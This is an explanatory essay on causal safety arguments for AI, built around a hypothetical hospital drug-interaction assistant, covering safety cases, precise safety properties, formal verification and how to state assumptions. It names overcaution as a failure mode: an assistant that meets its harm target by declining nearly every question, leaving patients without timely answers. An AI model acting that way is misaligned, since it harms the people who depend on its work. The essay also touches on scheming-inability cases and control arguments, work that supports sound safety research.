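# Causal safety arguments for AI: stating the assumptions and the safety property, and answering a skeptical reviewer

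## What is a causal safety argument?

A causal safety argument is a step-by-step explanation of why an AI system will be safe, in a precisely stated sense, if a set of stated assumptions holds. Its author names the mechanisms in the system's design, training or use that are supposed to make it safe. In each step, one state of affairs causes or prevents another. A reader who doubts the conclusion can then look for the step that fails.

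Interest in such arguments comes from how developers make AI systems. Engineers build an aircraft control system to a specification, and the same inputs give the same outputs. Developers of large AI models train them on huge amounts of data and find out afterwards what they can do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats this difference as the main reason older methods of showing safety can't be applied to AI unchanged. Nobody can tell from a design document whether a trained model is safe, and tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to test.

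### Safety cases

A causal safety argument is usually part of a larger document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems. The main claim of a safety case is about the outcome. In the paper's example, it is that the system's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The argument supports this claim and rests on the evidence. The case also needs a scope, which sets the conditions under which it holds: who can use the system, with what safeguards, and for how long before someone must write a new case.

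The burden of proof is on the developer, so a system is considered unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer must explain why the precautions are enough, not just list them.

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They spread as accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in the older approach, in which companies showed safety by following design rules. AI developers are still at an early stage in using them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Even in the older industries, Buhl and colleagues report, most practitioners think safety cases work, but there is little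 empirical evidence either way, and some critics think they create false assurance.

### Claims, warrants and defeaters

Most safety cases use one of two notations. In one of them, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is data or some other record, and an argument is the reasoning that connects them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) says that every claim must either break down into further claims or rest directly on evidence, with an argument making the connection in both cases.

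*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a small hypothetical fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline. Three supporting sub-claims cover incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and the emergency shutdown protocol.

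Those three sub-claims do not yet imply that the system is offline within seven days, because a report could sit unread over a weekend between two activities even if each activity ran to schedule. The argument therefore includes a side-claim that staff carry out the activities in sequence, without delay between them. This side-claim is a warrant, the stated reason why the material below a claim supports it. With the warrant, the step is logically valid and needs only two elementary rules. The first joins the sub-claims into a single statement ("all of these hold"). The second, modus ponens, combines that statement with "if all of these hold, the system is offline within seven days" to yield the claim. The warrant may still be false, but a reviewer can now challenge it because it is stated explicitly.

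Lower in the argument, the evidence for the sub-claim about the shutdown protocol is a successful test. This step also needs a warrant, namely that the test resembled real conditions. Barrett and colleagues attach a defeater here, a specific doubt that would undo a claim or a step if it were true. In their invented case, the defeater is that there is evidence staff will not follow the protocol under pressure.

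Different types of defeater need different repairs. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a past emergency in which the shutdown took two weeks. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as a wrong clock in the test. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, if the test went just as recorded but everybody knew the date in advance, it shows little about a real emergency, and a better clock wouldn't fix that.

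Unstated warrants are fairly common in real safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists missing warrants and unresolved defeaters among the problems in a case Google DeepMind published for one of its models.

The other notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), is a flow chart. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses rectangles for goals, which are the claims, and parallelograms for strategies, which are the ways of supporting a goal. The data at the bottom are called solutions. In GSN, the shutdown fragment would start with the goal "offline within seven days", followed by the strategy "argue over the activities in order", then a sub-goal for each activity, with a reference to the test report under the last one. GSN is widely used in high-risk industries; Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters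 of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form. The choice of notation usually matters less than whether the author has written down the warrants.

### An invented example: the hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors and nurses an assistant that answers typed questions about drug interactions, such as whether a patient taking one medicine can safely start another. The assistant is a language model, a program that produces text, and its developer has trained it further on questions and answers about medicines. It either answers a question or declines it. Declined questions go to the pharmacist on duty, which takes more time. Staff may act on an answer without checking it, so a wrong answer could lead them to give a patient two drugs that are unsafe together.

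### Other grounds for calling a system safe

The hospital's managers will want a reason to trust the assistant, and the first one they see will probably be a test result. The developer asked it several thousand questions, and pharmacists found none of the answers dangerous. Trusting the assistant because of this result is inductive reasoning, from observed cases to unobserved ones. Lee and colleagues note that the strength of such reasoning depends on how representative the tests were and how much they covered, and that it cannot guarantee future behaviour. There are far more drug combinations than anyone can test, and there will be new drugs next year.

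A developer might instead point to a standard. In the taxonomy, this argument is roughly that the system follows the developer's safety framework, and that no system that follows the framework poses an unacceptable risk. The argument depends almost entirely on the second claim, so Buhl and colleagues hold that a safety case built on a framework must also justify the framework, for example by explaining why a system below the framework's capability thresholds is safe enough to release.

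Another kind of safety argument relies on a system's resemblance to one that has been used safely. Lee and colleagues give the example of a new diagnostic tool with the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed, so the new tool is presumably safe too. This is a sensible start when there is little other evidence, but the argument gets weaker with every difference between the two systems. It also doesn't explain why the older tool was safe. If it was safe because its users happened to be specialists, a new interface that brings in non-specialists removes the reason it was safe.

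A causal argument for the assistant would have to explain how its training and the safeguards around it keep dangerous answers from reaching patients. This explanation is useful mainly because circumstances change. When the hospital starts stocking a new drug, the old test results don't cover it, and the assistant may no longer resemble another hospital's system, but someone who knows the mechanism can ask whether it still works.

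Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of much of the existing work on AI safety cases. In their view, it treats a system as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it at release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to deploy because engineers made decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. Testing, such as checking what a bird strike does to a propeller, is one step among many.

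An aircraft engineer can draw on a mature theory of materials and loads, but nobody has a comparably precise theory of what training does to a large neural network. Causal arguments about AI therefore rest on premises that would make an engineer uncomfortable, and they still need tests. But a tester can check a single link in the argument, such as whether the assistant declines when asked about a drug that was absent from its training data, instead of sampling the assistant's answers and generalising to all of them.

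### Where the 2026 taxonomy puts causal arguments

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the arguments they found by kind of support. Their summary lists five types, and their full taxonomy adds a sixth, capability-oriented arguments.

| Type of argument | Ground for safety | Example, adapted from Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Layers of safeguards together meet the safety criteria | If the automatic filter fails, a human reviewer is the second barrier |
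| Comparative | The system is no worse than a baseline, or is similar to a safe system | The error rate is no higher than that of humans, at 95% confidence |
| Risk-based | Estimated risk is below a limit, or the developer follows a risk framework | A risk score of 0.18 against a limit of 0.25 |
| Causal or explanatory | Known mechanisms or fixes control the hazard | Engineers trace crashes to a memory fault and remove it |
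| Capability-oriented | Controls or the model's own limits rule the harm out | A system without network access cannot send data out |
| Normative | The system conforms to recognised standards or principles | The developer complies with an established safety framework |

The causal type has two forms. In a dependability argument, the system is safe because of its design. When a fault occurs, it falls back to a safe state and hands control to a person. A root-cause argument starts from a failure that has already happened. In one of the paper's scenarios, an AI risk-management system keeps crashing after long use. The engineers consider a memory leak, corrupted user data and overheating, find by testing that the leak is the cause, and fix it, which stops the crashes. This is abductive reasoning, which infers the best explanation for an observation. It depends on expert judgement, and Lee and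 colleagues warn that it is prone to confirmation bias if nobody cross-checks the explanation.

A causal safety argument about a newly trained model needs more than this category, because it must also deal with failures that have not happened yet. It will often borrow from neighbouring rows of the table. For example, "The system has no network access, so it cannot send data out" is listed under capability, but it also states a plain causal link. Such overlap is expected, since the paper presents its types as ways of looking at an argument and lists the dependability argument under both the causal and the normative headings.

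In an older scheme, Clymer and colleagues sorted safety arguments by why the system would not cause a catastrophe: it is unable to (inability), outside measures stop it (control), it behaves well although it could do harm (trustworthiness), or credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference). An author can defend any of these causally or in some other way. For example, an author might support the claim that an assistant is trustworthy with a long record of good behaviour, or with a causal account of how training produced that behaviour.

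The table has no row for passing tests because Lee and colleagues class test results as a family of evidence that can support several types of argument. Their mapping of the literature suggests that the difficulty for causal arguments is a shortage of mechanistic evidence, which concerns how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. They list six studies as explicit instances of mechanistic evidence, compared with about forty for empirical evidence, such as tests and user studies.

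### Between an essay and a proof

An essay on why the hospital assistant is safe could be persuasive and still contain errors the reader doesn't notice. It might use "safe" to mean "medically correct" on the first page and "unlikely to cause complaints" on the fourth, or one of its premises might contain the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues say that both faults, equivocation and circularity, can remain even in a carefully drawn diagram.

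In a machine-checked proof, a computer program verifies that every line follows from the axioms and earlier lines, so it catches almost all mistakes of inference. But the theorem is about symbols, and no proof checker can establish that the symbol for "harmful answer" covers the things that hurt patients, or that the deployed software matches the model in the axioms.

A semi-formal argument falls between these. The author states every claim and step explicitly, proves some of the steps, and supports the others with evidence or judgement. For example, Natural Language Deductivism, the standard that Barrett and colleagues adopt, uses ordinary language but requires every deductive step to be logically valid and every inductive step to pass a credibility threshold that the author set beforehand. If the evidence for a claim passes the threshold, the rest of the argument treats the claim as if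 it were true.

Judging whether evidence passes takes some care, because a claim can look well supported merely because everyone believed it already. One measure that they describe compares the probability of a claim *C* before and after the evidence *E*:

log( P(*C* | *E*) / P(*C*) )

If a reviewer gave the shutdown protocol a 90% chance of working before the test and 92% after it, the measure is about 0.02 (in natural logarithms), and the test added almost nothing to the reviewer's confidence. If the reviewer had started at 30% and ended at 92%, the measure would be about 1.12. Practitioners are doubtful about putting numbers on such judgements, but comparing the reviewer's confidence before and after the test is useful even without them.

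A causal safety argument can also use mathematics. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call their arguments in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* "semi-formal". They begin with an informal account, then state their assumptions and prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous system.

A causal safety argument has to satisfy a skeptical reviewer, or skeptical interlocutor, who tries to reject the conclusion but grants premises that are reasonable on the evidence. The phrase is not an established term, though Barrett and colleagues recommend a similar role for outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. The willingness to grant reasonable premises matters as much as the skepticism, because a reviewer who accepted only proof could reject every argument about a trained system, good or bad, without reading it.

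## What exactly should the argument promise?

A safety property has to be precise enough that the developer and a critic would agree, looking back, on whether it held. "The hospital assistant is safe" is hard to argue for because nothing would count as evidence against it. If the assistant approved a dangerous combination of drugs, the developer could reply that the nurse phrased the question oddly, or that no system is perfect, and go on calling the assistant safe.

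Most useful properties fit one general form:

> If assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ hold, then P(harm H occurs in context C during period T) ≤ e.

Here P is a probability and e is a small number that the author fixes in advance. In the example from Buhl and colleagues, H is an event with at least 1,000 deaths, T is a year and e is one in ten million. The context and assumptions come from the scope of the safety case.

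### What goes wrong when a part is missing

The harm has to be an outcome, because "the developer tested the assistant thoroughly" could be true of an assistant that kills somebody. If the harm is vague, the author and the reviewer will argue over whether each incident counts. If the author replaces the harm with something easier to count, such as complaints, the developer can reduce complaints while patients still get hurt.

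If a safety argument doesn't state the context its number applies to, people will use the number where nobody has justified it, such as in a children's ward when the evidence came from adult wards. Software verification is a good example of how to define the context tightly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors at 239 specified entry points, for inputs under 64 MB, in a modelled computing environment. With the limit stated, anyone can see that the guarantee doesn't cover a 70 MB file.

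If a safety argument doesn't state the period it covers, readers can miss most of the risk. A harm with a 1 in 10,000 chance each day has about a 3.6% chance of happening within a year and about a 31% chance within ten years, if the days are independent. Systems also change, so the sample safety case in Buhl and colleagues' paper allows for only one year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and build software around it.

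If the bound e is missing, a critic will take the claim to mean that bad answers never occur, while a defender will take it to mean only that they are rare. The critic will then think a single bad answer refutes the claim, and the defender can go on holding it after almost any number of them.

Unstated assumptions are harder to notice because the claim looks complete without them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in. Its failure rate is probably low, but only if driving conditions stay as they were during the test. If human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, that estimate no longer applies.

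Stating the assumptions also shows how much a small e is worth. The overall risk obeys

P(H) ≤ e + P(at least one assumption fails).

A developer might prove a bound of one in ten million, but a reviewer who gives the assumptions a 1% chance of failing can conclude only that the risk is below about 1%. Further work to tighten the bound is wasted until somebody has checked the assumptions.

### Absolute, probabilistic and asymptotic guarantees

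An absolute guarantee means that the harm never happens if the assumptions hold. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Dalrymple paper, gives the example of a guarantee that two subsystems will never operate at the same time (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). Engineers can prove statements like this about many control systems.

For a general-purpose AI system, an absolute property can easily be too strong. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim. They show that, under their definitions, a safe system that people trust to be safe cannot also match or exceed human ability at everything. Verification has limits too. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed verifier can settle every case, however much computing power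 it has. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, uses a proof in the style of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to support monitoring and updating AI systems continuously. These results concern what a method can do across all systems, so they don't rule out building a particular system that is easy to verify.

A probabilistic guarantee puts an upper limit on the chance of harm. The limit is called sound if the true probability is at or below it. One example is the bound that Bengio and colleagues prove on the chance of training a dangerous system. Tests can also support a limit, though a weaker one than people tend to expect. If *n* independent test questions produce no failures, the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. So 3,000 answers without a failure from the hospital assistant support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. In both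 cases, the test questions must resemble the ones staff will ask.

An asymptotic guarantee describes what happens as some resource, such as computing time or training data, grows without limit. For example, a program might search for questions the assistant gets wrong and eventually try every possible question. If it ran forever, its estimate of the failure rate would be correct. After a week, it may have missed a whole family of these questions, and the guarantee can't be used to calculate how likely that is. To calculate it, the author needs a convergence rate, a formula for how much of the space of possible questions the search has covered after a given time. Arguments built on debate training also rely on asymptotic guarantees.

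### Guarantees about a model of the world

A proof about symbols can leave much about the real world unproven. Ammann's post quotes an example from a critic, Andrew Dickson, about the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the lander would reach the ground intact, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

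Sometimes an author can put a price on this gap. Suppose somebody proves that a system meets its specification for *n* steps according to a model, and there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the system should then meet the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a thousand, this is about 90% after 100 steps and only 37% after 1,000. To stay above 99% for 1,000 steps, the model's error rate can be at most about one in 100,000 per step. This is one reason to make the guarantee for short periods and renew it. The value of ε is an input to the formula, and someone has to support it with observations.

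### Security as a game

Cryptographers had to solve a similar problem, since "secret" is about as vague as "safe". They define security by describing a game between a challenger, who runs the encryption scheme, and an adversary, which can be any program within stated limits. A standard version for secret-key encryption goes like this:

1. The challenger generates a secret key.
2. The adversary submits messages of its choice and receives their encryptions.
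3. The adversary submits two new messages of equal length.
4. The challenger flips a coin, encrypts one of the two and sends back the result.
5. The adversary may request more encryptions, and then guesses which message it received.

Blind guessing is right half the time, so security depends on the adversary's advantage, |P(correct guess) − ½|. Under the concrete definition, the scheme is secure if no adversary running for at most *t* steps and making at most *q* requests has an advantage above a stated ε. Under the asymptotic definition, it is secure if every efficient adversary's advantage shrinks towards zero very fast as the key gets longer, but this doesn't specify how long the key must be.

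This definition has all the parts of the general form. The harm is that the adversary wins more often than chance would allow, the rules are the context, the limits on steps and requests take the place of a time period, and the main assumption is usually that some mathematical problem is hard. The adversary's powers are also explicit, and changing them changes the property. Some schemes that are secure in the first game fail if the adversary may also ask for decryptions of other messages. The definition's omissions are clear too. The two messages must have equal length because the scheme isn't expected to hide length. The game also doesn't cover an attacker who times the computer's calculations, and some systems with correct proofs have failed to such attacks.

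Until recently, a gap usually remained between proofs of this sort and the programs people run. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, closed much of it for the messaging protocol Signal. Their AI agents proved properties such as authentication and forward secrecy (stealing today's keys does not expose earlier messages) for the machine code of Signal's reference implementation. A proof checker accepted about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust.

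An author could define the safety property for the hospital assistant as a game. The adversary might be a pharmacist with an ordinary staff account and 500 questions, who wins by getting the assistant to approve a dangerous pair of drugs. Resisting this adversary is a much stricter property than a low error rate. An assistant that is wrong once in 10,000 ordinary questions could lose the game in an afternoon, because the pharmacist picks the questions. Which property the hospital needs depends on who will use the assistant. An error rate over ordinary use is a reasonable choice for doctors and nurses, who aren't trying to make the assistant fail, but it would be a poor choice for a system that the public can attack.

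### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a general method for producing guarantees about AI systems, which they call Guaranteed Safe AI. They grade the possible versions of each of its three parts by how much safety that version would provide.

| Part | What it must deliver | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A prediction of what follows from each output of the AI system, covering every effect relevant to safety | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model verified against the laws of physics |
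| Safety specification | A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of human judges | Hand-written formal rules for a comprehensive set of safety properties |
| Verifier | A guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model | Ad hoc tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

The framework needs a world model because harm usually happens outside the computer. Without one, a verifier can check only which outputs follow which inputs, for instance that the assistant never prints a certain sentence. Any claim about patients also requires a description of what staff do with that sentence. The model must also represent both uncertainty with known odds and uncertainty where nobody can give odds, in which case it should allow for every possibility in some range.

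The specification has to be something a system can satisfy completely, so that the system has no incentive to keep optimising once it has done so. It also has to remain reliable while the system is optimising to satisfy it. A proxy for harm that works well in ordinary situations may no longer match real harm once a capable system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

Verification can work without an explanation of how the AI system works. In one common design, the system must submit a proof with each proposed action to a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which is far easier than finding it, and blocks the action if the proof fails.

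### The objection from incomplete specifications and models

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time listing the threats and asking directly whether each is serious. Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that the data a proof would need about the starting conditions are mostly out of reach. Specifying safety is also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harmful advice" from a chatbot is very hard to formalise, since whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who takes it. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations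 for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, so better tools would not remove them.

Proponents answer that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. Ammann adds that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 49. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that can happen, along with some things that can't. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with events and hand control to a simpler backup when the two don't match.

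I expect a skeptic to accept the first point and challenge the second, because a sound model can be useless. "Any two drugs may harm any patient" is a safe model of pharmacology, but an assistant using it could never approve anything. In comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that models both sound and informative are feasible for the problems that matter. The disagreement is clearest over machines that synthesise DNA. Hatfield-Dodds thinks proving a sequence harmless to humans would take centuries of biology. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, replies that a biosafety board can keep a list of permitted sequences, so the only proof needed is that the machine makes nothing else. This works, but it moves the hard judgement to the board, and the machine must refuse every useful sequence not yet on the list.

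Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and suggests power grids and supply chains as better candidates. Her doubt about chatbots is directly relevant to the hospital.

Verifiers have advanced quickly since then, but progress on specifications has been slower. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream, since a proof checker rejects a bad proof no matter how plausible it looks. The proofs for Signal and the 123 libraries came within a year, though these were for software, where the "world" is mostly a processor whose behaviour its makers have documented. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal specifications usually gets the syntax right but often gets the meaning wrong, so a proof built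 on such a translation may prove the wrong thing. World models with formal guarantees also "remain challenging to construct", according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

The British research agency ARIA has backed a programme in this tradition with £59 million, led first by Dalrymple and now by Ammann. The programme has changed course twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that it dropped a plan to fund specialised AI systems because general models were improving faster than expected and would soon have the needed skills anyway. Then, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes, it cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA's reason was again the speed of AI progress, not a failure of world modelling. Still, the programme now starts in the one domain where the critics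 already thought formal methods worked. Its revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, says that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit with care. Hatfield-Dodds made a fairly similar point about moving the problem, but he treated it as a reason for doubt, while Ammann treats it as a research task.

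### The property for the hospital assistant

For now, then, the hospital can't have a formal proof about its patients. It can still have a precise property:

> Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the assistant's answers are confidently wrong about a dangerous interaction, in this hospital, for one year.

Each term needs a definition that two pharmacists would apply in the same way. An answer is any reply except a refusal. A dangerous interaction is a pair of drugs that the hospital pharmacy's reference list marks as dangerous on the day of the answer. An answer is confidently wrong if it presents such a pair as safe and doesn't tell the reader to check. The reference list, like Omohundro's list of permitted sequences, replaces a question about biology with one that a clerk could answer by looking it up.

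The 1 in 10,000 is a rate, and the general form also needs a probability that the rate will hold. Let *N* be the number of answers in the year and *W* the number that are confidently wrong. The full claim is that, if the assumptions hold,

P(*W*/*N* ≥ 1/10,000) ≤ 5%.

The hospital chooses the 5%. Suppose staff receive 200,000 answers in the year. The assistant must then make fewer than 20 such mistakes. If each answer had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the assistant would miss the target about half the time. To miss it no more than 5% of the time, the chance per answer must be no higher than about 6.5 in 100,000. The mistakes probably won't be independent, though. If the assistant is wrong about one common pair and staff ask about that pair thirty times, those answers alone would put it over the limit.

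The failure rate also depends on which questions are counted. If only 1 question in 100 concerns a dangerous pair, 2,000 of the 200,000 answers do, and 19 mistakes among them would be a failure rate of nearly 1% on the questions where the assistant matters most. A skeptical reviewer might well ask for a second limit that counts only those questions.

The property also doesn't cover harm from interactions missing from the reference list, wrong doses, or false alarms that keep a patient off a useful drug. A mistake that causes a rash counts the same as one that causes a death.

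The largest omission is harm from declining to answer. An assistant could meet the target by declining nearly every question, but the questions would then pile up with the pharmacist on duty. A nurse who has waited two hours for an answer may guess, or a patient may go without treatment. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a similar effect in a study of AI agents that use software tools to carry out transactions, where blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

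One remedy is to add a second property, for example that the assistant declines at most 1 question in 20 and the pharmacist answers 95% of the declined questions within fifteen minutes. Another is to use a form of specification from ARIA's thesis that limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. The hospital would then compare harm to patients with and without the assistant, counting harm from delays and guesses as well as from wrong answers. That is much closer to what the managers care about, but someone would have to estimate how many patients would be harmed in a year without the assistant.

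## How should the assumptions be chosen and written?

A guarantee generally starts with "if assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ hold", and an author can often shorten that list by changing the system's design so that an assumption becomes unnecessary. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a 2017 dialogue about computer security by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is built around this idea. One of the speakers, a security professional, describes a system's security as resting on a story about why the system is safe. Programmers who worry about attackers usually imagine particular attacks and block them one by one, which Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia. The rarer skill is to ask which statement in the safety story might be false, and whether the system could be safe without relying on it.

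### Hiding the key or hashing the password

The simplest way for a computer to check passwords is to keep a file of everybody's passwords. The safety argument for this design assumes, among other things, that no attacker can read the file. A programmer worried about this might move the file to a protected part of the disk and encrypt it. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so the key must be on the machine too, and an attacker who can read the file may be able to read the key too. The programmer could encrypt the key with a second key, hide that somewhere else, and continue until there are seven keys in seven places.

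Each key is another obstacle, but the safety argument still needs the assumption that attackers can't read certain parts of the disk. The obstacles also tend to fail together. Someone who has found the first two keys has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and will get the other five the same way. The special code for hiding the fourth key may even contain the bug that lets them read the disk.

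A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password. The hash is a string of characters that is easy to compute from the password but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to turn back into it. At login, the computer hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored string. An attacker who copies the whole file still has no password to type at the login screen. The argument now depends on the assumption that nobody can reverse the hash, but cryptographers have studied that question for decades, while perhaps three people have examined the code that hides the fourth key.

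Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. When somebody told him that an AI system was unlikely to improve its own abilities very fast overnight while nobody was watching, he answered that the design shouldn't depend on this guess. Instead, it could measure the improvement and, past a set amount, suspend the system until a programmer has checked it. Similarly, if a system may use only methods that its operator has approved, nobody has to assume that the operator will be quick enough to forbid a bad one. Both designs still assume that the measuring and blocking work, but engineers can test that in advance.

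### When more defences help

Yudkowsky would still protect the file of hashes, in case somebody has secretly broken the hash function. He would also add random characters to each password before hashing it, in case a user has chosen a weak one. He prefers a story in which any one of several defences is enough, rather than one in which all of them must work. But he wants at least one defence strong enough to rely on alone. Someone who doesn't understand cryptography might apply twenty homemade codes in sequence, thinking they can't all be breakable. In the dialogue, an intern breaks all twenty in an afternoon.

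Extra parts can even make a system weaker. The Arbital article *AI safety mindset* gives the example of Enigma, the German cipher machine. In 1926, its makers added a reflector, which sent each letter back through the wheels. This scrambled the text more, but it also prevented the machine from ever encoding a letter as itself, which greatly helped the codebreakers.

A longer list of assumptions is sometimes better than a shorter one. Yudkowsky says that "it's better to use two true assumptions than one false assumption". For example, the security of a password system could depend on the single assumption that "nobody can read the password file", or on the two assumptions that "nobody can reverse the hash" and "every password is hard to guess". The two assumptions are much easier to make true.

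The wiki entry *Security Mindset*, by abramdemski, says a safety argument should use as few assumptions as possible, each very certain, and conclude with a meaningful guarantee. An author can cheat by meeting any one of these requirements at the expense of the others. For example, joining two assumptions with "and" shortens the list without removing any doubt, and a weak enough guarantee can usually be derived from very safe assumptions.

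### Writing assumptions as plain facts

Yudkowsky suggests writing the safety story down and asking of each assumption, "Do I really believe that?" This doesn't work with an assumption like "the login system keeps out attackers", which just restates the hope that the system works. Words such as "secure", "enough" and "too hard" have the same fault, because they describe what the author wants. The author should keep asking why until only neutral facts are left. In the dialogue, "the password is too hard to guess" turns into two statements:

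- Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as the results of 50 coin flips.
- No attacker can make more than a trillion guesses in total.

We can now calculate the risk. Fifty coin flips have about 1.1 quadrillion possible results, so a trillion guesses have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding the password. A company that wants that chance to be at most one in a million needs more than 50 bits.

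The dialogue breaks the second statement into three claims: the system rejects guesses less than a second apart, the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and the attacker uses fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so this allows about 780 billion guesses, which is below a trillion. But these claims only cover guesses made through the login screen. An attacker who has copied the file of hashes can guess on other computers, where there is no one-second delay. At a billion guesses a second, a trillion takes about 17 minutes. The limit therefore fails in the situation that hashing was meant to make safe, which would be hard to notice if the assumption were written only as "the password is too hard to guess". The company needs longer passwords or a hash function that is slow to compute.

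A safety claim that relies on bad inputs being rare also needs the assumption that nothing is selecting for them. A program that takes one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly not find one of these before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one. An AI system that searches for high-scoring outputs can also select for rare failures, because it can land on an output that scores well for the wrong reason.

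### Kinds of assumption

The argument for the hospital assistant needs assumptions of several kinds, and they differ in how anybody would find out that they were false.

| Kind | Example for the hospital assistant | What would show it false | When someone can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Every pair on the pharmacy's reference list was in the training data with the right label | One missing or mislabelled pair | Before use |
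| Model | The assistant is wrong no more often on staff questions than on test questions | More errors in a sample of real answers | Partly before, fully only during use |
| People | Staff type the full names of both drugs | Logs with abbreviations, or with one drug left out | In a trial, then during use |
| Environment | The ward computers run the version that the developer tested | A version number that doesn't match | Before use and every day afterwards |
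| Meaning of terms | Two pharmacists agree on which answers are "confidently wrong" | Disagreements when both mark the same answers | Before use |

The developer can check the training data, but the hospital usually can't, so a reviewer for the hospital has to see audit results or treat the assumption as unverified. Even a perfect audit wouldn't show whether the assistant learned what was in the data.

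Assumptions about people can stop being true because the system can change how people behave. In a two-week trial, nurses may type carefully and call the pharmacist whenever an answer looks odd. A year later, they may trust the assistant, type "warf + asp?" and not call anyone. A good trial result is weak evidence about how nurses will behave a year later, so someone has to keep reading the logs to check whether the assumptions still hold.

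Some flaws in how a term is defined can also be found only through use. Two pharmacists may agree perfectly on which drug pairs the reference list marks as dangerous while the list omits a harmful pair, and the omission may well go unnoticed until a patient is harmed.

### Load-bearing premises

A long list of assumptions is little use to a reviewer who has time to check only a few. Strategic planners have long had the same problem. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), which describes a method developed for the US Army, calls an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. Dewar's later book of the same name calls such assumptions load-bearing and separates this from how vulnerable they are. In a plan for a romantic dinner, the assumption that the other person is free that evening is load-bearing. It is vulnerable on a first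 date but fairly solid on a spouse's birthday. The assumptions to worry about most are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

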